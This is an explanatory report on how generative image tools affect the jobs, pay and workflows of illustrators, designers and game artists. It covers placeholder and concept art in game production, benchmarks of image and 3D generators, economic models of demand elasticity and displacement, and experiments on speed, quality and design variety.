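# Generative AI and the work of artists and designers: evidence on jobs, pay and AI placeholder art in games

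## Creative work, image generators and how game art gets made

A generative image tool is software that makes or edits pictures from a text prompt or another image. A user can type a request for a watercolour of a lighthouse keeper in a yellow coat and get a finished-looking picture in seconds, or upload a drawing and ask for a different coat. The tools reached the general public in 2022. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. One example image costs about two and a half cents, according to the price calculator in OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers.

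Before image generators, anyone who wanted a book cover or a monster for a card game had to draw it, license it or pay an artist. The economic question is whether the tools are a substitute for artists, meaning that demand for artists' work falls as the tools get cheaper, or a complement, meaning that demand rises. A narrower question for game studios is whether a team that tests its idea with AI placeholder art later hires fewer artists, or hires more because it can afford to test more ideas.

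The claim that "AI replaces artists" can mean fewer jobs, fewer hours for the same people, lower prices for pictures (say, $150 instead of $300), studios no longer hiring beginners, or illustrators spending their days correcting generated hands. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a studio can keep all six of its concept artists but end its internship. Economists use "displacement" to mean the loss of work, hours or pay because a task passes from a person to a machine. Artists' tasks can change without any displacement, and a loss of entry-level openings is easy to miss because no one is laid off.

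Two more effects matter for the totals. The scale effect is the extra demand for artists when cheaper production leads to more projects. Crowd-out is the fall in work made without AI when AI-made work enters the same market. Exposure, a separate concept, is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. It doesn't measure jobs lost, and a highly exposed occupation can grow.

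### The artists and their pay

Illustrators draw for books, magazines, packaging and games. Graphic designers combine type and images into logos, adverts and layouts. Games also need other specialists. According to *The games production cycle*, a tutorial from Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, concept artists come up with the first ideas for characters and places, usually in 2D, and 3D artists build the objects. Texture artists paint the surfaces of those objects, animators make them move, and an art director keeps the game's look consistent. In a small team, one person does several of these jobs.

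Official statistics cover only part of this workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special Effects Artists and Animators* page lists 57,100 US jobs in that occupation in 2024, which includes people who make 2D and 3D models for games. Software publishers, which include game publishers, account for 8% of the jobs, and 62% are held by self-employed people. Median pay is $99,800 a year, compared with $61,300 for graphic designers, but the wage survey excludes the self-employed, so the $99,800 figure covers only about 22,000 of the 57,100 jobs.

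How artists are paid determines where a fall in demand shows up first. Salaried artists stay under contract when demand dips, and employers seldom cut wages outright. They are more likely to stop advertising new jobs first, then let temporary contracts lapse, and only later lay people off. Headcount can therefore look healthy for some time while openings for new artists disappear.

Artists on commission are paid an agreed price for each piece, so losing clients or accepting lower prices directly reduces their income. For example, an illustrator who completes 40 commissions a year at $200 each earns $8,000. If a quarter of the clients switch to an image tool and the rest bargain the price down to $160, the illustrator earns $4,800, a fall of 40%. An employment survey would still count the illustrator as self-employed and show no change.

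Royalties and licences pay artists for each sale or use of an existing picture, such as a photograph in a stock library. New AI pictures compete with an artist's whole back catalogue at once, so income can fall even if no client leaves, because buyers pick other pictures from the same search results. Artists may also gain income if an AI company pays to train on their catalogue. Many artists mix all three kinds of income, so a fall in one can push them towards another, which makes changes in both harder to interpret.

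### From pitch to release

Studios don't agree on the names of the stages of game development. SMU (2024), a university in Texas that teaches game development, places the prototype in pre-production, while the *Game development process guide* from RocketBrush, a studio that sells game art, lists it under production. The order of events is still fairly stable. A team of eight might, for example, start with an idea for a game about salvage divers on a flooded moon.

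The team starts in pre-production, the stage in which a small group tests an idea before full funding and staffing. Its first version is often a greybox, a playable prototype built from plain shapes with no finished art. The diver is a capsule, the wreck is a stack of cubes, and the team is testing only whether swimming through the cubes is fun. According to a development book published by Packt, an early playable version needs no polished art or even animation. Designers and programmers can build it without an artist, and some projects never get further.

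The team next adds placeholder assets, which are temporary pictures, models or textures that it means to replace before release. The capsule becomes a diver from an online asset shop, and the captain gets a portrait that a programmer scribbled in ten minutes. AI images are easiest to use at this stage, since standards are low and outsiders never see the result. They take paid work from artists if they replace a week of quick sketches by a junior artist, but not if they replace the programmer's scribble.

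Concept art consists of drawings that settle how characters, places and objects will look before production artists build them. It is usually the first work for which a studio pays artists substantially. GamesIndustry.biz's *An introduction to how game development pipelines work* describes pre-production as the time when a small team of artists and art directors produces concept art, character designs and storyboards. A concept artist may draw thirty divers so that the art director can choose one. Players never see most of that paid work, and image tools are good at producing the versions that get rejected. An art director can also use these tools to make mood boards or to brief the concept artist with a picture instead of a written description.

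The team then replaces some placeholders with better assets and builds a vertical slice, a short sample of the game at close to final quality. For the diving game, that might be one ten-minute wreck with finished models, lighting and animation. Making it takes at least one 3D artist and an animator, often on short contracts. The slice has both a technical and a commercial purpose. *Stages of Game Development*, an online guide, notes that studios often use it to win funding or approval. Generated pictures can fill the pitch document and supply icons or surface textures, but they are less useful for the diver, for reasons explained below.

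A publisher or the studio's own management then decides whether to fund full production, a decision developers call the greenlight. Most art jobs in games depend on it. A prototype with AI art may win approval that one with grey placeholder art would have missed, and the studio then starts hiring. But management may also respond to the AI art by approving a smaller art budget.

RocketBrush estimates that production can last from one to four years. Most of the artists work in this stage, as modellers, texture artists, animators and interface designers, either in-house or at outside art studios. A game at the alpha milestone has all its features but may still lack final assets, which the team completes by beta. Placeholders can therefore remain until late in production, and somebody has to find and replace each one. A leftover AI picture can become a public issue because a game's page on Steam,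 the largest shop for PC games, may carry an AI disclosure, a statement that the game contains AI-generated content.

### What the tools can do in late 2026

Image generators can now easily make one attractive picture, and the fastest setting of OpenAI's November 2026 model takes about six seconds. But games need many consistent pictures, such as the same diver in forty poses with the same scar and the same number of air tanks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that an earlier version could already produce up to eight images from one prompt with the characters and objects unchanged, and OpenAI advertises the new one as keeping characters consistent through rounds of editing. However, OpenAI's developer guide still lists recurring characters among the things its models occasionally get wrong, along with precise placement in structured layouts. The guide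 deserves more trust than the launch post because it describes weaknesses in the company's own product.

*MDMR-Bench*, an outside test by Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), tested image models on 2,390 tasks, each of which required combining material from several reference pictures. An AI judge answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about every result, and it agreed with a panel of people about 85% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, released in April 2026, came first, with 87.4 out of 100 for preserving the details of the references and 84.5 for leaving alone whatever the prompt had not asked it to change. Its predecessor from December 2025 scored only 56.8 on the second measure, so this weakness is shrinking quickly, and OpenAI has released two newer versions since the test. Models did worst at transferring human features such as expression, pose and clothing, which make up most of character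 art. Scores also fell by about ten points as the number of references in a task rose from two to four.

Making exact edits to generated images is still partly manual. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* tells users to repeat their constraints if results drift, and to paste the approved change back into the original picture when every other pixel must stay the same. An artist can do this in minutes with an ordinary image editor, but someone has to notice when it's needed. For 2D games, few steps remain after that. *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026) describes software that turns approved concept art into a sprite (a flat image that moves around the screen) and checks each finished asset against its slot in the game's design.

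3D art is harder to generate because a model that looks good may still be useless in a game. *AssetGen*, a paper from Meta (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), lists what an artist does by hand. The artist shapes the object as a mesh, a surface made of small polygons, and keeps the polygon count low enough for the game to run smoothly. The artist then cuts the surface and flattens it like the skin of an orange so that a flat picture can wrap around it, a step called UV unwrapping, before storing fine surface detail in an image and painting the texture. Meta's system does all this from one picture in about 30 seconds. In a blind comparison, evaluators who could turn and inspect 195 of its models gave it 2.80 out of 5 for general quality and 2.96 for geometry, slightly more than they gave the one commercial rival. The models also have no skeleton, which a character needs before an animator can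 move it.

Tencent's *Hunyuan3D Studio* (2025) claimed to turn a single concept image into a model that meets the technical requirements of game engines. Such claims are hard to check. A survey of the field, *From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds* (2026), notes that researchers rarely report whether a model loads into an engine without manual repair, and that no standard test exists for topology, the way the polygons connect. In *Cyc3D*, Zhang (2026) tested five generators by making an image of a generated object from a new angle, feeding that image back in and comparing the two shapes. The shapes drifted with all five, and in the worst cases an office chair lost its base and armrests. There has been progress on topology, though. *Nexus* (2026) generates the polygon structure directly, and its developers had 3D practitioners judge the results blind in 1,221 comparisons.

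General-purpose AI agents can also build models by writing code. *GameAtlas* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 agents on 91 tasks from professional game production, with criteria written by game developers. On nearly every task, agents could submit up to five times, with feedback. The best agent averaged 69.1 out of 100, and the best score varied widely between kinds of work.

| Task | Best score out of 100 |
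|---|---|
| Match the camera to a reference picture of a finished scene | 99.1 |
| Rearrange layered 2D artwork for a new screen shape | 98.0 |
| Place supplied objects to match a picture | 94.6 |
| Simplify a detailed mesh | 93.3 |
| Write a renderer that reproduces a given look | 66.2 |
| Animate a character that already has a skeleton | 64.2 |
| Build a 3D object from pictures | 53.8 |
| UV unwrapping | 52.0 |

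AI agents arrange existing material almost perfectly but make new material only about half as well. In a typical failure, three agents that modelled Iron Man scored 88 to 95 for the silhouette but under 24 for the relief of the armour, which they had more or less flattened. Cost isn't the obstacle, since the top-scoring agent used about $17 of computing per task, roughly the price of twenty minutes of a median-paid American animator's time.

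Based only on what generative AI can do, artists who make single flat pictures should face the most pressure, and those who build and animate 3D characters should face less. This prediction is about tasks and may not hold for jobs.

### Separating AI from everything else

Demand for artists changes for reasons unrelated to image generators, such as advertising budgets shrinking or game publishers cancelling projects when borrowing gets expensive. A fall in illustration work after 2022 is therefore weak evidence by itself that image generators caused it. To separate these causes, researchers most often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period.

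Here is an example with invented numbers. A job site carries 200 illustration adverts a month before image tools arrive and 150 a year later. Over the same year its adverts for sound engineers fall from 200 to 180. The estimated effect on illustration is

(150 − 200) − (180 − 200) = −50 − (−20) = −30.

The comparison with sound engineers suggests that 20 of the 50 missing adverts would have gone even without AI, which leaves 30, or 15% of the starting level. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 50 to AI.

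The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the tools, adverts for illustration and sound engineering would have changed by the same amount. Researchers check this by looking at earlier years. If illustration was already losing 10 more adverts a year than sound engineering before any image tool existed, the estimated loss due to the tools falls from 30 to 20. The comparison group also has to be unaffected by AI. If AI music software caused 10 of the 20 lost sound adverts, the ordinary decline was only 10 and the true effect on illustration was −40. The estimate can also overstate the loss in illustration, because clients who save money on pictures may spend it on sound and so increase the number of sound adverts. As AI tools spread into more kinds of work, an unaffected comparison group gets harder to find.

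## When cheaper images raise or lower demand for artists

An artist who charges $30 an hour and needs 10 hours for a picture will charge about $300. If an image tool cuts the work to 4 hours, competition from other artists with the same tool should push the price towards $120. Each picture then provides artists with 60% less work, so the effect on artists as a group depends on how many more pictures clients order at $120. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by 1%.

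### The elasticity condition

Suppose the elasticity, e, is the same at every price and the hourly rate, w, doesn't change. A picture that takes h hours costs w·h, and clients order

Q = k(wh)^(−e)

pictures, where k reflects the size of the market. Total artist-hours are orders multiplied by hours per picture:

Q·h = k·w^(−e)·h^(1−e).

Since k and w stay the same, total hours vary as h^(1−e), so they rise as h falls only if e is greater than 1. If hours per picture fall from 10 to 4, orders must grow to 2.5 times their original number to keep total hours level. The table starts from a market with 100 orders of 10 hours each, or 1,000 hours.

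| Elasticity | Orders after the price falls | Total artist-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 158 | 632 |
| 1 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 395 | 1,581 |
| 2 | 625 | 2,500 |

*AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) uses demand to explain why employment in textiles, steel and cars first rose and then fell. During the 19th century, machines kept reducing the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but textile jobs multiplied because people bought so much more cloth. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) says closets were full by the mid-20th century, and cheaper cloth no longer brought in many extra sales. Demand for software still seems to be in the growth phase. Output per US developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, but total output has grown by about 9.3% a year, and the US has over 400,000 more developers than when ChatGPT came out.

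Cheaper images could raise or lower demand for artists who make commissioned pictures. A publisher needs one cover per novel whether it costs $300 or $120, and the saving is too small to lead it to publish more novels. But a self-published author who would have settled for a stock photo may pay for a cover at $120, and a tabletop game player may order a portrait of a favourite character. The elasticity can also change as the price falls, as it did for cloth, so an estimate from a 10% price cut is a poor guide to the effect of a 60% cut.

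The condition also assumes that prices follow hours. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi online freelancers in mid-2025, and some of their accounts fit this assumption. One former graphic designer said local freelancers once had an unwritten rule never to design a logo for less than five dollars, but logos later sold for one to three dollars. The designer mainly blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and only then template sites and AI, so the price drop can't be attributed to AI alone. The lower price may also mean a lower hourly rate, in which case artists could work as many hours as before and earn less.

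If pictures take less time to make but prices stay the same, the artists who keep their clients gain. An illustrator who still gets $300 for a picture that takes 4 hours instead of 10 earns $75 an hour. But clients have no reason to order more pictures, so total hours fall by 60% and some other illustrators lose their work.

### When the client runs the tool

The formula gives an absurd result for very fast tools. With an elasticity of 2, cutting the work from 10 hours to six minutes per picture would multiply total artist-hours by 100, yet at zero minutes there would be no artist-hours. The formula applies only when an artist works on every picture, so it fails when clients type the prompts themselves instead of hiring an artist.

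In the table's row with an elasticity of 1.5, clients want 395 pictures instead of 100. If they make 345 of those with an image tool, artists get 50 orders of 4 hours each, or 200 hours, which is 80% less work than before despite the higher demand for pictures. Artists would need to keep at least 250 of the 395 orders to avoid losing work. Cheap self-service may also raise the number of pictures well above 395, but artists gain from the extra pictures only if some of them lead to paid work.

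Growth in an occupation therefore requires more than elastic demand. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the technology must also be hard to substitute for labour. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), which simulates a labour market where firms can hire AI workers as well as people, shows that the elasticity needed to protect jobs can be well above 1. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at a demand elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 points at 8, because firms grew enough to take on AI without dropping people. In the 1.5 case, firms' failure to hire accounted for 13.0 lost jobs and layoffs for 8.6, so counting only layoffs would have missed most of the loss. The exact thresholds are specific to that simulation, but the mechanism should apply to studios too.

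In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a paper from OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) sorted over 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's job categories. Art and illustration accounted for 5.9% of the conversations but only 1.1% of Upwork's job posts in the first half of 2026, and its share of posts had fallen by 0.14 percentage points in a year. Video and animation accounted for 1.0% of conversations and 10.0% of posts, and its share of posts had risen by 1.38 points. This is consistent with clients making still images themselves but still hiring people for video and animation. But it's weak evidence of substitution, since many of the ChatGPT images are probably for things like birthday cards that nobody would have paid an artist to make.

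Clients can push prices down without using AI themselves. One of Hasan's interviewees, who does search and social media marketing, described clients who offer less and explain that they could do the work with AI. The artist then has to compete with the client doing it alone, which would take a few cents for the image and perhaps half an hour. Other interviewees described clients who keep the AI's first draft and pay only for the remaining work. A designer received AI-generated ideas as briefs and had to redo them, and a developer took over software projects that clients had built to "60 to 70%" before getting stuck. The remaining work is smaller but harder, so it tends to go to experienced people. Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly and four described changed client expectations, so these accounts illustrate how the process can work but don't establish how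 common it is.

Clients can most easily take over jobs made up of few tasks. Imas explains this in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* with a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which a job's output is the product of the quality of all its tasks, and quality depends on the hours the worker puts in. For example, an in-house illustrator might split a 40-hour week evenly between four tasks: briefing, sketching, rendering and corrections. If a tool does two of them as well as the illustrator did, the illustrator can spend 20 hours instead of 10 on each of the others. Their quality doubles, so output quadruples. If the tool did its two tasks half as well, output would stay the same. The assumption that twice the hours means twice the quality is generous, but there is still good reason to keep the illustrator, because the tool can't do the other two tasks.

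A one-off portrait commission involves little besides making the portrait, so once an AI tool can do that, the client has little left to pay for. Employers have more reason to invest in automating the last remaining task of a job than one task out of twenty, because only automating the last one saves the whole salary. An artist in a varied job could therefore become steadily more valuable until the final task is automated.

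### Prototypes and greenlights

A game studio is a client with two kinds of art to buy. It needs some art for every prototype and much more for the few games it approves for full production. Total artist-hours are

H = N·a + G·b,

where N is the number of prototypes, a is the artist-hours in each, G is the number of greenlit games and b is the artist-hours in each of those. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measurements.

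A studio that makes 10 prototypes a year at 100 artist-hours each and greenlights one game that needs 1,000 more hours uses 2,000 hours of art. If AI placeholder assets cut the art in a prototype to 20 hours and nothing else changes, the total falls to 1,200 hours. To get back to 2,000 by making more prototypes, the studio would need 50 a year if it still greenlit only one game, because 50 × 20 + 1,000 = 2,000. If it instead kept greenlighting one prototype in ten, each prototype would add an average of 120 hours (20 for the prototype and a tenth of a 1,000-hour game), so about 17 would be enough.

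The table assumes, for simplicity, that concept artists do all the prototype art and production artists do all the rest.

| Case | Prototypes | Greenlit games | Concept artists' hours | Production artists' hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| AI placeholders, nothing else changes | 10 | 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| More prototypes, one greenlight | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
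| Greenlights grow with prototypes | 16.7 | 1.67 | 333 | 1,667 | 2,000 |

In the last row, total hours have recovered completely, but concept artists have lost two-thirds of their work and production artists have gained two-thirds. A headcount of "game artists" would show no change. The scale effect does create work in this case, but for different people from the ones who lost it, and a concept artist can't quickly switch to animating characters.

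A studio might also not reach 17 prototypes, because art is only part of the cost of each one. Suppose programmers and designers spend another 500 hours on each prototype. The tool cuts the total from 600 hours to 520, so the budget that paid for 10 prototypes pays for about 11.5. If the number of greenlit games rose in proportion, artists would get roughly 1,385 hours of work, still 31% less than before. To reach 17 prototypes, the studio would have to spend 44% more staff time on them and find the money to produce the extra games. A publisher that can fund one game a year will still fund one, however many good pitches it sees. It may choose a better one, but that helps artists only if better choices lead to bigger budgets later.

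The result also depends on what the prototypes looked like before. If they were greyboxes, artists lose no work, and each extra greenlit game adds 1,000 hours. If the team paid a concept artist for each prototype, artists could lose 100 hours per prototype. Nine-tenths of those hours went into games that the studio then cancelled, which is the work management would most like to cut.

Production hours might change as well. If a greenlit game needs proper concept art after all, concept artists could regain 100 hours, giving them 300 instead of 200. If management decides that some of the generated art is good enough to ship and production hours fall to 800, the total drops to 1,000, half of what it was. Production hours per greenlit game matter most here, and the prototype stage alone doesn't determine them.

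### Simple tasks and expert tasks

An hour of a senior artist's work is a different product from an hour of a beginner's, a difference the discussion so far has ignored. In *Expertise*, the economists Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that the effect of automation on a job depends on which of its tasks are automated. In their model, a job is a bundle of tasks, some of which need training, and anyone who holds the job must be able to do all the tasks that remain for people. If automation removes the simple tasks, the remaining job is harder and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls compared with the rest of the economy. If it removes the expert tasks, almost anyone can do what remains, so employment rises and pay falls.

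Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the US, with opposite results for pay and employment. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their average inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose from about $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the pricing and record-keeping that had taken some training, and kept the counting and stocking. Over the same period, their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 and their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

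The pattern held across 303 US occupations. Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018, and scored a task as more expert when its description used rarer, more specialised words. Pay rose and employment fell, relative to other occupations, in those that lost inexpert tasks, and the opposite happened in those that lost expert tasks. Separately, losing more tasks reduced employment, as the ordinary view of automation would predict.

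The same task can be the expert part of one job and a chore in another. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply this to software. A senior engineer who hands basic coding to AI has more time for design and should earn more. A junior engineer's pay should fall, because basic coding is the skill the employer was paying for.

Concept art seems to work in the same way. Drawing thirty rough versions of a diver is a junior concept artist's main work, though an art director would find it a chore. When a tool draws them, the director still does the tasks that are hardest to learn, such as keeping a game's style consistent and knowing why one version works. The junior is left with typing prompts, sorting results and fixing small errors, which many people without art training could learn quickly.

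The argument therefore predicts higher pay for senior artists and lower pay for juniors, but also more people doing junior work. The increase in junior work is doubtful for studios. A developer in Hasan's interviews claimed that junior positions had disappeared and that one senior designer could now do the work of four people. If the director types the prompts, no simplified junior job remains for newcomers. Autor and Thompson assume that someone in the occupation still has to do the remaining tasks, and that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above 1. They acknowledge that saturated demand could also explain the fall in accounting clerks. The prediction about employment therefore again depends on the elasticity condition, while the prediction about relative pay looks safer.

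Fewer junior jobs now would also mean fewer senior artists later. Autor and Thompson note that firms can't all hire only people with experience from other firms. They expect apprenticeships, or something like medical residencies, to replace the lost junior jobs if expertise is valuable enough. This may happen in art, but a studio that trains a junior can then lose that artist to a competitor. Each studio therefore has a reason to leave the training to others.

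### Must some human artists remain?

Li (2024) argues in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* that AI can't fully replace people who make creative work, however good the technology gets. The argument draws on a paradox in finance. If market prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather any, and prices would stop reflecting it. Likewise, if AI cheaply met everyone's need for content, nobody would create anything new, and AI would have only stale material to learn from.

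In the model, everyone wants content. A fraction λ of people create it themselves at cost C and get a benefit R. The rest use AI at a lower cost c and get a benefit r(λ), which is larger when more people create. People switch until both choices pay equally:

R − C = r(λ) − c.

With R = 10, C = 6 and c = 1, a creator nets R − C = 4. AI users must also net 4, so r = 5. If the benefit from AI is r = 10λ, then λ = 0.5 and half of the people create.

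The conclusion that some people always create rests on one assumption, r(0) = 0, which means that AI output is worthless if no one is making new work. If AI trained on existing pictures instead gives a benefit of 6 even when nobody creates new ones, AI users net 5, creators net 4, and nobody creates. Li's assumption is reasonable for news, where last year's articles can't cover today's events. It's much less reasonable for a dragon on a card or a lighthouse keeper in a yellow coat, since centuries of existing pictures of such subjects won't go out of date. Li also concedes that the result may change if AI can learn directly from the physical world, and for pictures a camera might be enough to make that possible.

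Even with the assumption, the result rules out only a human share of exactly zero, so one creator in a thousand would satisfy it. The human share shrinks as AI improves or gets cheaper. If c falls from 1 to 0.1 in the example, the fraction of creators falls from 50% to 41%. Li's text describes the effect of cost the other way round, but the equation gives this direction. People in the model create only for their own use and nobody hires an artist, so the model contains no wages, fees or jobs.

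An artist can lose all her sales to an AI that depends on her work for training. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside pictures from an AI trained on both. The platform needs the weaker creator's data. If it doesn't pay for data, it has to keep the price of creators' work low enough for her to sell something, or she leaves with her data. If it has to share AI revenue with creators, it can raise that price until she sells nothing, and she stays because her share of the AI revenue covers her costs. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases. Both creators are better off with payment, even though the weaker one no longer sells any pictures. This result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data, which many artists whose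 work is already in a trained model can't do.

### A market without a middle

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, predict that the market will split into three groups by skill. The least skilled creators leave, those in the middle switch to AI, and the most skilled carry on working by hand. The paper assumes that AI work is nearly free up to a certain quality but can't exceed it. People can exceed it, but the cost of their work rises with the square of its quality, and buyers pay extra only for the difference between human and AI work.

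An invented example shows why mid-quality handmade pictures disappear. AI pictures score 65 out of 100 for quality and cost almost nothing, buyers pay $2 for every point above 65, and a picture of quality q costs the artist q²/180 dollars of time. A picture of quality 70 costs about $27 to make and sells for $10, while one of quality 95 costs about $50 and sells for $60. The artist breaks even at a quality of about 85, so nobody makes pictures between 65 and 85 by hand. Artists who work in that range are in trouble even though their pictures are better than AI's.

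The prediction that the least skilled creators leave is harder to justify. The paper's proof assumes the same profit from using AI at every skill level. If that profit is positive, even the least skilled creator should adopt AI instead of leaving, and if it's negative, nobody should adopt it. The prediction needs the further assumption that skill still helps people who work with AI. Autor and Thompson's argument implies the opposite for beginners, who would enter once the tool removes the need for training.

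Zhang and Zhang report that the average price falls by 72%, but their own table implies a fall of about 42%. In that table, the price of human work falls from 2.32 to 2.00 and AI work sells at 1.10, with 12.8% of consumers buying human work and 35.4% buying AI work, so the average is about 1.34. Even if every buyer had chosen AI work, the average would have fallen by only 53%. The share of consumers buying human work falls only from 14.4% to 12.8%, because most buyers of AI work previously bought nothing. Creators' revenue falls by about 23%.

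A separate simulation in the same paper follows 50 human creators and has a much worse outcome for them. Their number drops almost to zero before settling at 18% of the original group, or nine people. This isn't evidence that some creators would survive, because the researchers searched for settings in which some do and penalised those in which everyone disappeared early. They also assumed that AI learns creative skills much more slowly than technical ones, which largely explains why the survivors are the more creative ones.

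The cap on AI quality matters most, and the paper sets it at 65% of human quality in the creative dimension. In the invented example, raising the AI's score from 65 to 70 moves the artist's break-even point from about 85 to 95. At 75, even a perfect picture costs about $56 to make by hand and sells for $50, so there's no market left for handmade work. On some measures, such as leaving the rest of a picture unchanged when another part is edited, image generators have improved by more than that within months. The prediction that a skilled group survives at the top therefore depends on a guess about where AI quality stops rising.

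## Experiments on what image tools do to creative work

Economic models rely on assumptions about how much time an image tool saves and how good its pictures are. Experiments can measure both. They can also measure whether people who use the same tool produce similar work, an effect that is easy to mistake for a change in quality. If ten concept artists each use one to design a diver, all ten may finish sooner and make better pictures than they would have drawn by hand, but every picture may show a brass helmet in teal light.

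### Speed

The closest thing to a proper trial of professionals comes from Figma, which makes software for designing apps and websites. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) asked 50 product designers and 50 product managers to make the same three changes to a social media app: turn its light colours dark, add a "Help and Support" entry to a menu, and build a comment panel that opens on a click. A random half of each profession could type requests to Figma Make, an AI tool, and the other half edited by hand. Moderators stopped timing when the result matched a reference picture.

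Among people who finished the tasks, those with the tool were about 20% faster. The product managers, who don't design for a living, accounted for most of the gain. The designers' overall saving wasn't statistically significant, and they saved time only on the most complex task. An experienced designer can probably add a menu entry about as fast as they can type a request for one. But with only 25 designers in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest saving. Figma staff designed and analysed this trial of their own product, although an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

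The same result may not apply to illustrators, because the participants had a reference picture and didn't need to decide what to make, which is a large part of an illustrator's job. Research on other professions doesn't offer much guidance either. In the trials with programmers that Stewart and colleagues review, the effect of AI ranges from 55% less time to 19% more.

*GenTune* (2025) describes a tool that helps professional environment designers, who draw the places in games and films, correct parts of a generated picture. Two studios used it on commercial projects for three days, and every participant reported working more efficiently and spending less time explaining ideas to clients and directors. But nobody timed them against colleagues working by hand, and the controlled part of the study compared the tool with a weaker version of the same AI tool. The results are therefore better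 evidence of which AI tool designers like than of how much time AI saves.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,234 people recruited online had 40 minutes to make adverts for a think tank's annual report. Each worked with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o, and didn't learn which until the end. Those with an AI partner made 50% more adverts each.

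That figure is per person. The totals imply about 3.8 adverts per person in the human pairs, or about 7.7 per pair, and about 5.8 for each person paired with an AI agent. Replacing the second person with an AI agent cut a team's output by about a quarter and its human labour by half. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment didn't measure how much AI adds to one person's output.

Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee (2024) studied artists on an art-sharing site who had started using image generators such as Midjourney. According to a summary from Boston University's Digital Business Institute, *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*, these artists produced twice as many works in the first month, and the gain then settled at about 25%. The study is observational, and the artists chose whether and when to adopt the tools, so other changes in their lives may explain some of the increase. For example, someone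 who has just left a day job has more time both to learn a new tool and to post pictures. Posting more pictures also isn't the same as selling more.

### Average quality

Ju and Aral had 1,168 other people rate the adverts on a seven-point scale. Text from the human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher than text from the human pairs, but their images scored 0.14 points lower. Both kinds of team could use the same stock photos and the same image generator, DALL-E 3, so the image scores don't compare generated pictures with handmade ones. A likelier explanation is that two people were slightly better at choosing a picture than one person working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

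The researchers then paid to show about 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two groups' adverts did equally well, within the margin of error, on the share of viewers who clicked, the cost of each click and the time people spent reading the report, so small differences in rated quality may matter little to an advertiser.

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports a blind test in which 9,152 respondents looked at 50 pictures, some by people and some by AI. They couldn't reliably tell them apart, and AI pictures were slightly over-represented among their favourites. Respondents were 22 percentage points more likely to say a human made their favourite than their other answers and the picture's general appearance would predict. This tendency appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as strong for AI favourites as for human ones.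 People who disliked AI art showed it too, and they were more likely than others to think a human had made the AI pictures they chose.

Earlier laboratory studies cited in *Beauty Is Human* found that people rate works lower when they believe a machine made them. Viewers may therefore mark down an AI picture because of its label rather than anything they can see in it, which gives sellers a reason not to disclose that they used AI. These results do not show what people will pay, which can only be learned from real sales.

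In a blind test reported in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), two AI paintings averaged 3.3 out of 5 and two human paintings 3.2, a difference well within chance. The AI painting scored higher in the first pairing, 3.9 to 2.7, and the human painting scored higher in the second, 3.4 to 3.0. With only four paintings, a different selection could have put either side ahead.

Attractive pictures also aren't necessarily inventive. *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* compared AI images with work by artists and non-artists. Adding a person's idea to a basic prompt brought the AI images' creativity ratings close to those of the non-artists' work, but not the artists'. The ratings suggest that much of the creativity in a good AI picture comes from whoever wrote the prompt. Stable Diffusion is an older family of image models, so the gap may have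 narrowed.

Zhou and Lee's adopters also saw their audience ratings on the site rise by up to 50% over time. Again, artists who were already improving may have been more eager to try new tools.

### Variety

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment on design fixation, the tendency to stick to the first example one sees. Sixty people with some visual design experience, mostly students, had 20 minutes to sketch as many chatbot characters as they could. Everyone saw the same example character, which had 14 distinctive features. A third got no help, a third could search Google Images and a third could use Midjourney V4.

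The Midjourney group copied more from the example. The paper's estimates imply that a typical sketch shared about 3.3 of the 14 features with the example without help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. Most of the extra copying therefore seems to come from looking at pictures on a screen, and little from AI in particular. Image search is also a fairer comparison than no help, because few working designers start a project without looking at references.

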